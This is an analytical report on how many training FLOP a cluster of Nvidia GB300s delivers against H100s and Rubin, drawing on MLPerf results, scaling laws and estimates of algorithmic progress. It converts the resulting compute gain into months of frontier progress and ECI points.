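A pipeline with eight stages is idle 18% of the time with 32 batches and 5% with 128. Unequal stages waste more time, because every stage has to wait for the slowest. DeepSeek-V3 is hard to divide into equal stages because its first three layers differ from the rest and it has extra calculations at the end. Nvidia rearranged the stages until they differed by less than 1%, which made training 4% faster.

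Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. A small part of the model, the router, chooses the experts for each token, and the token's data then goes to the chips that hold them. If the router chooses the same expert for many tokens at once, the chip that holds it falls behind and the others wait.

All four methods make the run's speed depend on its slowest chip. Suppose each chip has a one in 100,000 chance of stalling during any given step. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, at least one will then stall in 63% of steps. If a stall doubles the length of the step, the whole run takes 63% longer. The ordinary processors that give the chips their instructions can also cause delays. Nvidia found that small variations in their timing could build up into longer delays in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. It changed its software so that the chips could complete a whole training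 step without those processors.

Memory can also limit useful speed. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A developer that runs short of memory can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If it does this for the whole model, the chips perform eight operations for every six useful ones, so a quarter of their work is repetition.

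Better software can recover some of these losses. On DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia gained 4% from balancing the stages, 8% from sending data between experts while the chips were calculating, 5% from faster routing, and a little over 8% from combining small operations and running them without involving the ordinary processors. These gains compound to about 27%. The GB300's measured speed on the model rose by the same percentage over three months, from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s, on unchanged chips.

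### Why 72 linked chips help mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model reduces arithmetic but increases data traffic. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 220 billion operations to train on one token, while a dense model of the same size would need 4 trillion. But it sends each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers. Each expert receives 7,168 numbers and sends 7,168 back. This exchange happens twice during training, once for the prediction and once for the adjustments, for a total of around 13 million numbers per token.

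At the speed Nvidia measured, each GB300 trains on 6,338 tokens per second. If the experts are all on other chips, it has to send about 84 billion numbers per second, which is 84 GB at one byte per number or about 170 GB at two. The links inside a GB300 rack let each chip send 900 GB per second (the 1.8 TB/s on the specification sheet counts both directions), so this traffic uses 10 to 20% of their capacity. The network between racks carries only about 100 GB per second per chip in each direction, so expert traffic alone would take up most of its capacity at one byte per number and exceed it at two.

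With 72 chips on one fast link, a developer can keep this traffic inside the rack. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 10.7 TB of the rack's 20.7 TB of memory, which leaves room for intermediate results. On H100s, the developer would have to spread the model over at least 17 eight-chip servers, and most tokens would cross the slower network between servers to reach their experts. Developers can reduce that traffic by restricting each token to experts on a few servers, but this limits which experts the router can choose.

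The link helps most when the chips can calculate and communicate at the same time. Nvidia reports that nearly all the expert traffic in its DeepSeek-V3 training overlaps with calculation once a step is under way. Dense models have no experts, so they gain less from the large rack, although they can still use it for tensor parallelism.

### How speed changes as the cluster grows

MLPerf Training, a set of tests that MLCommons runs, is the best public source of measured training speeds. Chip makers and cloud companies train the same models on their own systems, and the tests measure how long each system takes to reach a set quality. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that each entrant repeats a test several times, discards the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. Most results are still uncertain by roughly 5%.

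The DeepSeek-V3 test shows how the number of chips affects training time, in minutes:

| Chips | GB300, June 2026 | GB300, November 2026 | Rubin, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | – | 31.96 | 16.12 |
| 1,024 | – | 8.03 | 4.14 |
| 2,048 | 5.54 | – | – |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | – | – |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 1.53 | – |
| 10,240 | – | 1.38 | – |

The June times are CoreWeave's and come from MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026). Google ran the test on 256 GB300s. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* lists the times for the two largest clusters and for Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell.

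Training speeds up almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to about 1,000. Rubin trained the model 3.9 times as fast with four times as many chips, an efficiency of 97%. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, credits the software and the links within and between racks. Larger clusters are less efficient. Doubling CoreWeave's cluster from 2,048 to 4,096 chips made training 1.8 times as fast, and doubling it again sped training up by only another 1.5 times, though the company calls these results near-linear. In November, ten times as many GB300s trained 5.8 times as fast, an efficiency of 58%. Google's own chips also lose efficiency in larger clusters, with 96% up to 4,096 chips and less at 8,192.

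Part of this loss comes from the test itself, because reaching the set quality takes a roughly fixed amount of training. Each added chip leaves less work for the others, but the exchanges between them don't shrink as quickly. The developer can keep the chips busy by feeding in more text per step, but beyond a certain point the model needs more text in total to reach the same quality.

A real training run has far more work to divide among its chips than an MLPerf test does. At the speed Nvidia measured in June, the 1,024 GB300s would perform about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in their eight minutes, a millionth of what the 100,000 GB300s deliver in 100 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips may therefore lose less efficiency than the largest MLPerf clusters, or it may lose more because it has ten times as many chips to synchronize and some will fail during the run. Nobody has entered a cluster that large, so MLPerf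 results can't confirm the assumed 40%.

### Nvidia's claims for Rubin and the measured gains

When Nvidia (2026) described Rubin in January, it said that developers would need a quarter as many chips to train a model. A later post from Nvidia promises "up to 4x better training performance" than Blackwell. The November MLPerf round, version 6.1, was Rubin's first, and it showed much smaller gains. In the comparison that Nvidia (2026) published with the results, the new chip was twice as fast as the GB300 on one test and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six:

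| Test | Kind of training | Chips of each type | Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Mixture of experts, from scratch | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | Mixture of experts, from scratch | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense, from scratch | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Dense, partial fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Mixture of experts, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
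| DLRMv4 | Recommendation system | 128 | 1.4 |

The DeepSeek-V3 times of 8.03 and 4.14 minutes have a ratio of 1.94. If each time could be off by 5%, the true ratio is between about 1.75 and 2.15. Nvidia also chose which results to compare, although it names the MLPerf entry behind each figure.

The choice of baseline explains part of the gap between 2 and 4. Nvidia advertised a gain over "Blackwell", which could mean the GB200 or the faster GB300. According to Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, the GB300 trains up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200s. Nvidia attributes the difference to more memory and a larger power budget in its technical post on the June round. CoreWeave compared Rubin with the GB200 in the November round. Rubin was 2.7 times as fast at training DeepSeek-V3 with 256 chips of each type, and 1.9 times as fast at training Llama 3.1 8B with 72 of each (7.16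 minutes against 13.70). CoreWeave calculated these ratios from the published results, and MLCommons has not verified them.

Precision accounts for some of the rest. Nvidia rates a group of racks with 1,152 Rubin chips at 60 exaflops (60 million trillion FLOP/s), or roughly 50,000 trillion per chip, presumably at 4-bit precision. That is more than three times the GB300's 4-bit peak. A training run gets the full benefit only for the operations it does in 4 bits, and only while arithmetic limits its speed.

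The other work quickly reduces the gain. Suppose a GB300 spends 70% of its time on arithmetic that Rubin does 3.3 times as fast, and 30% on work that Rubin doesn't speed up at all. The overall gain is then 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 3.3), or about 1.95. If the GB300 splits its time equally between the two, the gain is about 1.5. These shares are invented, and Rubin does speed up some of the other work, since its links within the rack are twice as fast as the GB300's. But the examples show that a chip with more than three times the peak speed can easily give the gains in the table.

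Developers who switch from the GB300 to Rubin gain little from memory capacity, because both chips have 288 GB. The earlier switch from the GB200 to the GB300 brought 50% more memory, which let developers avoid some recalculation and use smaller groups of chips.

Reinforcement learning is near the bottom of the table. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and the model is adjusted to favour the better ones. Much of the time is spent writing answers, which depends on memory bandwidth, and the chips that make the adjustments may have to wait for them. Adding chips also helps less. CoreWeave's 256 GB200s completed the Qwen3.5 test in 22.78 minutes, and 1,024 Rubin chips took 10.44 minutes. That is only 2.2 times as fast, with four times as many chips that are two versions newer. Hardwareluxx suspects the cause is a limit on how far the workload can be divided, or on communication.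 Google reduced the waiting on its own chips to less than 3% of the time by generating answers and training simultaneously.

The software for a new chip is also less mature. Nvidia made each Blackwell chip 42% faster on Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model from Meta, between two MLPerf rounds in 2025. According to Hardwareluxx, better software made the same Nvidia hardware 20 to 85% faster in the November 2026 round, depending on the test. Nvidia has already repeated three of the tests on Rubin with newer software and got shorter times, but MLCommons has not verified them. If Rubin gained another 42% on DeepSeek-V3 while the GB300 gained 10%, the ratio would rise from 1.94 to 2.5, still well short of four.

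### Choosing a conversion factor

To convert between chip generations, a developer should use measured training times from a test close to the training it plans. The test should compare two systems that train the same kind of model to the same quality, with the same number of chips and software from about the same time. The older system should use the chip the developer wants to replace. Hardwareluxx warns that server design, networks and software all affect MLPerf results, so the results don't measure the chip alone. This is less of a problem for a developer that rents complete systems, because it gets the servers and network along with the chips.

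Without a suitable measurement, the developer has to use the ratio of peak speeds, and the error can go either way:

| Replacement | Peak speeds compared | Ratio of peaks | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 → GB300 | 16-bit with 16-bit | 2.5 | over 4 |
| H100 → GB300 | 8-bit with 4-bit | 7.6 | over 4 |
| GB300 → Rubin | 4-bit with 4-bit | about 3.3 | 1.4 to 2.0 |

Quantum Zeitgeist reports that GB300s train Llama 3.1 405B over 4 times as fast as Nvidia's Hopper generation, and partially fine-tune Llama 2 70B nearly 5 times as fast. Nvidia reports a smaller gain for ordinary Blackwell chips. In November 2025, 2,560 of them trained Llama 3.1 405B in 18.79 minutes, three times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips had in an earlier entry. The Blackwell run used 4-bit training and newer software, so the chip accounts for only part of the gain. Some of the software improvements would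 probably have made the Hopper chips faster too.

For the swap of 100,000 chips, a factor of 2.5 is therefore a reasonable central estimate, assuming that the number of bits used in training and the utilisation stay the same. If the developer also moves its training to 4 bits and the model learns equally well, the factor could be about 4, and 100 days of training would be equivalent to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the old fleet. If the GB300s are harder to keep busy than the H100s were, the factor could be 2 or slightly less.

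A developer that uses its cluster for several kinds of training needs a combined speedup that accounts for the share of time each kind takes on the old chips. Suppose it spends half of its GB300 time training a mixture-of-experts model from scratch, where Rubin is twice as fast, and half on reinforcement learning, where Rubin is 1.4 times as fast. The same work on Rubin takes 0.5 ÷ 2 + 0.5 ÷ 1.4, or 61%, of the old time, so the combined speedup is 1.65. A 100-day programme would therefore take 61 days on Rubin, rather than the 25 days the developer would expect from the advertised factor of 4.

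## Converting training compute into capability

In 100 days, the developer's 100,000 GB300s deliver about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 2.5 times as much as the H100s they replace. A model that uses all of it should score about 5 points higher on the ECI than one trained on the H100s, an improvement that takes the leading developers about four months. There is strong evidence that more compute improves models, but the four-month figure depends on much weaker evidence about how quickly methods improve.

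### Predicting a model's loss

During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to this token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it 15% would have a loss of about 1.9.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula, a scaling law, to the results:

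> loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Nobody can predict every next word, so it is well above zero.
- *A* ÷ *N*^α is the extra loss because the model is too small. *A* sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
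- *B* ÷ *D*^β is the extra loss because the model has seen too little text, and *B* and β work in the same way.

Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Under an earlier scaling law from OpenAI, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which used about the same training compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

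The published values of the five constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published values worse. The new values are

> loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2,085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

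They recommend about 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla's training, while the original values imply about 70. For the two clusters, the corrected formula gives:

| | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Best number of parameters | 1.9 trillion | 3.1 trillion |
| Best number of training tokens | 30 trillion | 47 trillion |
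| Loss from limited model size | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Predicted loss | 1.868 | 1.860 |

The original unrounded values give 1.777 and 1.766. The level of the loss therefore differs between the two versions, but it falls by about 0.01 in both. Both are long extrapolations, since the H100 run uses almost 600 times as much compute as Chinchilla's. The constants are also specific to dense models and to the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used. A developer today would fit its own constants using small models trained on its own data.

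### Why a small fall in loss matters

The loss falls from 1.868 to 1.860, or by less than half of 1%. However, 1.817 of the loss is *E*, which no amount of compute can remove. The part that the developer can reduce falls from 0.050 to 0.043, or by 15%. Each further 2.5-fold increase in compute would remove 15% of what is left, so the loss would fall by a little less each time.

Gopher and Chinchilla show what such a difference can mean in practice. The corrected formula puts their losses at 2.000 and 1.974, a gap of 0.026. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher. The swap to GB300s lowers the predicted loss by about 30% of that gap. (The same fall in loss need not add the same number of points at a different level, so this doesn't predict a gain of two points.)

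Test scores can rise this much because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Nearly any model can predict "of" after "in front". In a calculation, a few tokens determine whether the answer is right, and a model can get much better at predicting those while its average loss barely changes.

Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 98% of the time, it completes the whole task 13% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 37% of the time, so halving the error rate per step almost triples the success rate.

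However, the formula can't predict which tasks will improve. Some of the fall in loss may come from slightly better guesses at product codes and surnames. Finding out how compute affects useful work requires comparing compute with test results.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress, which includes better training data, as the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. If that factor is 3, matching a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later.

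The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew 2.7 times a year, which most people round to 3. A similar study of image recognition found a halving time of 9 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year.

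A later estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. Epoch AI uses the same method for the ECI, on a different scale. They then assumed that

> capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and *b* measures how good the methods are. Estimating *k* requires models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. There was enough data to do this for three generations of Meta's Llama models, and the average *k* was 0.168. With *k* fixed at that value, *b* could be calculated for other models, and among frontier models it rose by 0.297 a year. To get a year's improvement without better methods, a developer would have had to multiply its compute by *e*^(0.297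 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

The result depends heavily on *k*:

| Models used to estimate *k* | *k* | Algorithmic progress per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

Each value of *k* comes from only four models. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but see no strong reason to leave it out, so their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

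Some estimates are higher still. For each level of capability, Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year for the median level and about 60 a year for a weighted average. Scher forecasts a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

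This method can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. As an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter points out, a line through those two models implies progress of more than 200 million times (5¹²) a year.

Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. Once a large model exists, a developer can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but a developer that already has the best model has no better one to copy. For a developer that wants to train a new leading model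 on its GB300s, progress of 3 to 6 times a year is a more suitable assumption than 60.

The newsletter essay's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, including improvements after the main training run, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It also describes many possible problems with the data. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. Developers also rarely publish how much compute they use, and they may tune their models to the benchmarks that researchers use to measure progress.

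### Where the improvement comes from

If methods became 10 times more efficient each year, they would have improved by a factor of a million in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. It is hard to see how the differences between the two models could account for that. Their designs are broadly similar, except that DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with better attention and various smaller changes.

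Better training data may explain much of the progress in converting training compute into capability. GPT-2 learned from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, with little further selection. Developers now filter text carefully, write new text with other models, and pay for expert material. Surge AI, a company that supplies such data, reportedly had over $1 billion in revenue in 2025. Beren Millidge argues for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he notes that changes to model designs and training procedures have recently begun to contribute more.

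Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea with public models and data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Switching from GPT-2's kind of web text to a modern filtered collection made a larger difference than switching from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. But they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

The other explanation is that some methods help more as training runs get larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced newer components of a modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes each saved less than half of the compute, and together they saved less than the individual results suggested because their benefits overlap. All the changes tested, including the change of basic design, combined to make small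 models only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study found for 2012 to 2023.

They then compared two basic designs at different scales. The LSTM, the usual design before 2017, reads a text in order and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, can compare each token directly with earlier ones. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, the LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as the early Transformer.

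The balance between model size and the amount of training text also matters more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that moving from OpenAI's scaling law to that of Hoffmann and colleagues made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute, but hardly more efficient in small runs. They can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

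These figures are based on very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the comparison at 2023 compute levels extrapolates the trend by a factor of more than 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data and left out reinforcement learning and other training that follows the main run. They show convincingly that the gain from a method can depend on scale, but the exact factor of 352 is much less certain.

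Some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports tests on a model with 165 million parameters, in which three methods that work at any size gave a combined gain of 3.5 times. It also reviews earlier studies and estimates that the Transformer gave a gain of 10 to 50 times in large runs. Another of its examples is multi-query attention, which shrinks the KV cache. Researchers saw little benefit when they tested it in 2019 on models that had memory to spare, but it became valuable once models were large enough to run short of memory.

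The opposite can also happen. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering the training data helped when compute was low and hurt when it was high. It also cites two studies that found larger gains from mixture-of-experts models at larger scales, although one estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and the other a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP.

### Why hardware and methods don't separate cleanly

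If a method's value depends on the size of the training run, nobody can divide past progress neatly into a hardware part and an algorithm part. Suppose a developer invents a method that gives no gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a tenfold gain at 10²⁶. The developer needs both the method and a cluster large enough for the bigger run to get the tenfold gain.

Measured algorithmic progress then includes some progress that came from buying more chips. Forethought shows how much, using figures from an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2025, methods became 21,400 times more efficient as training runs grew. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same methods would have been only 155 times more efficient, and efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7.

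The measured growth in efficiency also depends on which older model is the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models whose efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

The developer with new GB300s could therefore gain more than the extra compute, because methods it tried and rejected on small models may start to work on larger ones. It can't count on this, since most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found came from the Transformer, which every major developer already uses.

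### Turning 2.5 times the compute into months and points

The conversion compares the one-off gain from the swap with the yearly growth in effective compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. If methods improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold. The swap is then worth

> ln 2.5 ÷ ln 15 = 0.34 years, or about 4 months

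Converting this to ECI points requires the rate at which the best score rises. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81. The ECI sets these models at 150 and 130, so one unit on their scale is about 24 ECI points. The best score rose by 0.55 units (about 13 ECI points) a year over the whole period they studied, and by 0.69 units (about 16 points) a year after April 2024. At 15 points a year, four months of progress equals 5 points.

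Different assumptions about methods change the answer:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | What 2.5 times the compute is worth | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 6.8 months | 8.5 |
| 3 times | 15-fold | 4.1 months | 5.1 |
| 6 times | 30-fold | 3.2 months | 4.0 |
| 10 times | 50-fold | 2.8 months | 3.5 |
| 20 times | 100-fold | 2.4 months | 3.0 |

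The swap is worth fewer months when methods improve faster, because each month then brings more progress from other sources. An error in the estimate of algorithmic progress has a limited effect, though, since raising the estimate from 3 to 20 times a year reduces the swap's value by less than half. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a deliberately cautious 10-fold growth in effective compute, which makes the swap worth 4.8 months.

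The value of *k* allows a check that doesn't depend on the rate of algorithmic progress. With *k* at 0.168, multiplying compute by 2.5 raises capability by 0.168 × ln 2.5 = 0.15 units, or 3.7 ECI points. The three generations of Llama give between 2.6 and 4.4 points. All of these are below 5, so 4 to 5 points is a fair central estimate.

Scale-dependent methods raise the estimate. If methods would have improved only 1.9-fold a year at constant compute, about three quarters of the progress in effective compute came from larger training runs, and the swap is worth a little over five months.

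The hardware factor is also uncertain. At 15-fold growth, the swap is worth 3 months if the factor is 2 and 6 months if it is 4.

Ho and colleagues found a relation between their capability scores and time horizons that fits past models well, with an R² of 0.85. It implies that the 4 to 5 points from the swap would lengthen a model's time horizon by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.2. A model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours would then succeed at half of those that take 18 to 22 hours. The relation may not hold for longer tasks.

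These figures assume that:

- the developer uses the whole cluster for one training run, and has enough good text for it;
- its methods are as good as those of the leading developers, and stay the same when it changes chips;
- capability keeps rising by the same amount each time compute multiplies by the same factor;
- methods help equally at all scales, except where the estimate allows for scale-dependence.

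The 2.5-fold gain in compute from switching to newer chips comes only once. If the largest training runs keep growing 5-fold a year, a developer needs another 2.5-fold increase every seven months to keep up. New chip generations don't arrive that often, so most of the growth has to come from more chips or longer runs.

### A test on 809 models

One way to check that compute matters this much is to compare many developers' models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly training compute, release period and developer were each associated with a model's score when the other two factors stayed the same.

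The paper measured performance in log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), after correcting the scores for lucky guesses. On this scale, an improvement from 50% to 58% counts about as much as one from 85% to 89%, where there is less room to improve. Ten times the compute added 0.789 to the log-odds across all models, but only 0.467 for the larger models of ten major developers.

The swap would raise a score of 50% to 58% if the first figure is right, or to 55% if the second is. A score of 85% would rise to 89% or 87%, respectively. The lower estimates are more relevant to a developer with 100,000 chips.

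Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. From the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, to the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, performance rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute added 2.9, industry-wide progress in methods 0.7, and the difference between the two developers 0.3. GPT-4.5 also did worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models would suggest, which subtracted 1.3.

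That result depends on an unreliable outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Mertens and colleagues used because OpenAI has not disclosed the figure. The estimate looks far too high. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024, 386,000 H100e, would have needed ten months to deliver that much compute, running nothing else. If the true figure is a tenth of the estimate, compute added about 2.1 to the log-odds rather than 2.9, which would still be by far the largest contribution. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without models from that source, and compute still dominated at the frontier.

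Compute explains much less of the variation in scores away from the frontier, and only about a third of it across all 809 models. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same result. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. A poor choice of data or training method can therefore easily cancel out a 2.5-fold hardware gain.

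The regression also gives an independent estimate of algorithmic progress. Methods that all developers shared became 7.5 times more efficient between the first period and the last, about 20 months apart. That is a little over a threefold improvement per year, close to the 2024 estimate.

The study leaves out reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use while reasoning. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, compute explained less of the frontier's progress, though it remained the largest factor. Nearly all leading models are now reasoning models, so the estimate of 80 to 90% is probably too high for them. A regression on existing models also can't prove causation. Developers with a lot of compute tend to have more researchers and better data, which may account for some of the effect attributed to compute.

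### Five laboratories compared

If compute alone determined capability, the developers with the most hardware should have the best models. Epoch AI estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers in December 2025. The ECI figures below for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 are approximate conversions of scores from Ho and colleagues.

| Developer | Capacity, Dec 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Model | ECI, approximate |
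|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | GPT-5 | 150 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Best model in late 2025 | 145 or higher |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Claude Opus 4 | 141 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | – | – |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Grok 4 | 147 |

Google's figure follows from the finding that the ten best models, some of them Google's, were within about 0.2 units of each other. Ho and colleagues' list of notable models includes none from Meta.

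OpenAI and Google had the most compute and, as expected, were at or near the top in capability. But SpaceXAI scored higher than Anthropic with about half the capacity. The comparison includes too few developers, and the ranges overlap too much, to establish how closely capability correlates with fleet size.

A developer's total computing capacity can be a misleading guide to its models' capability, because a developer with a smaller fleet can put a larger share of it into one training run. OpenAI had 2.8 times SpaceXAI's capacity, but SpaceXAI used roughly five times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI served about a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that only about half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training. With *k* at 0.168, the capacity ratio would predict a lead of about 4 points for OpenAI. GPT-5 led Grok 4 by about 3 points, but the near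 match is a coincidence, since Grok 4 was the model trained with more compute.

The dates don't match either, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI released the models in the table between May and August 2025 and trained them on the hardware they had in the months before. A single score also can't show a developer's specialities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predict on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. If the index included more coding tests, Anthropic would rank higher.

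### Better models from less compute

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about 13 ECI points. By the estimate above, switching to GB300s would add less than half that.

Reasoning is the best-supported explanation. GPT-4.5 answered directly, while GPT-5 can reason at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning improved early reasoning models' performance on science and mathematics questions about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. With *k* at 0.168, a tenfold increase corresponds to 9 points, about two thirds of the difference. But the estimate covers only the kinds of question on which reasoning helps most, and GPT-5 also uses more compute for each answer.

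Better data and training methods presumably account for the rest, but OpenAI has published too little to show how much each contributed. Distillation may also have contributed. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that OpenAI might have trained o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, partly on GPT-4.5's output. If so, GPT-4.5's training compute contributed to its successors' capability, and counting only their own training compute gives too low a figure.

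Chinese developers have achieved a lot with far less hardware, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. US export controls had limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, so it used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Josephson reports that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million H100-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier. The developer with 100,000 H100s could match DeepSeek's chip-hours in 28 hours.

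Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers. In early 2026, open-weight models lagged the frontier by four months, which corresponds to a 2.5-fold gap in effective compute if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Their lag of 8 ECI points corresponds to about six months, or a roughly four-fold gap. If a Chinese developer trains with a tenth of the frontier's compute, its methods or its use of other developers' models must explain why its models don't lag further.

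Efficient design explains much of DeepSeek's result, and DeepSeek has published enough for others to check this. Llama 3.1 uses all its 405 billion parameters for each token, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses. Both models trained on around 15 trillion tokens, so this difference alone accounts for most of the gap in chip-hours. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. American developers can now use these published methods with more chips, so the methods don't explain why the lag stays short.

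Distillation from American models could help explain that. It is possible because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers, and it would make catching up much cheaper than leading. Nobody outside the companies knows how much it contributes. The newsletter essay describes it as a likely part of how DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1 so quickly, but also cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, for the view that distillation is only part of the explanation.

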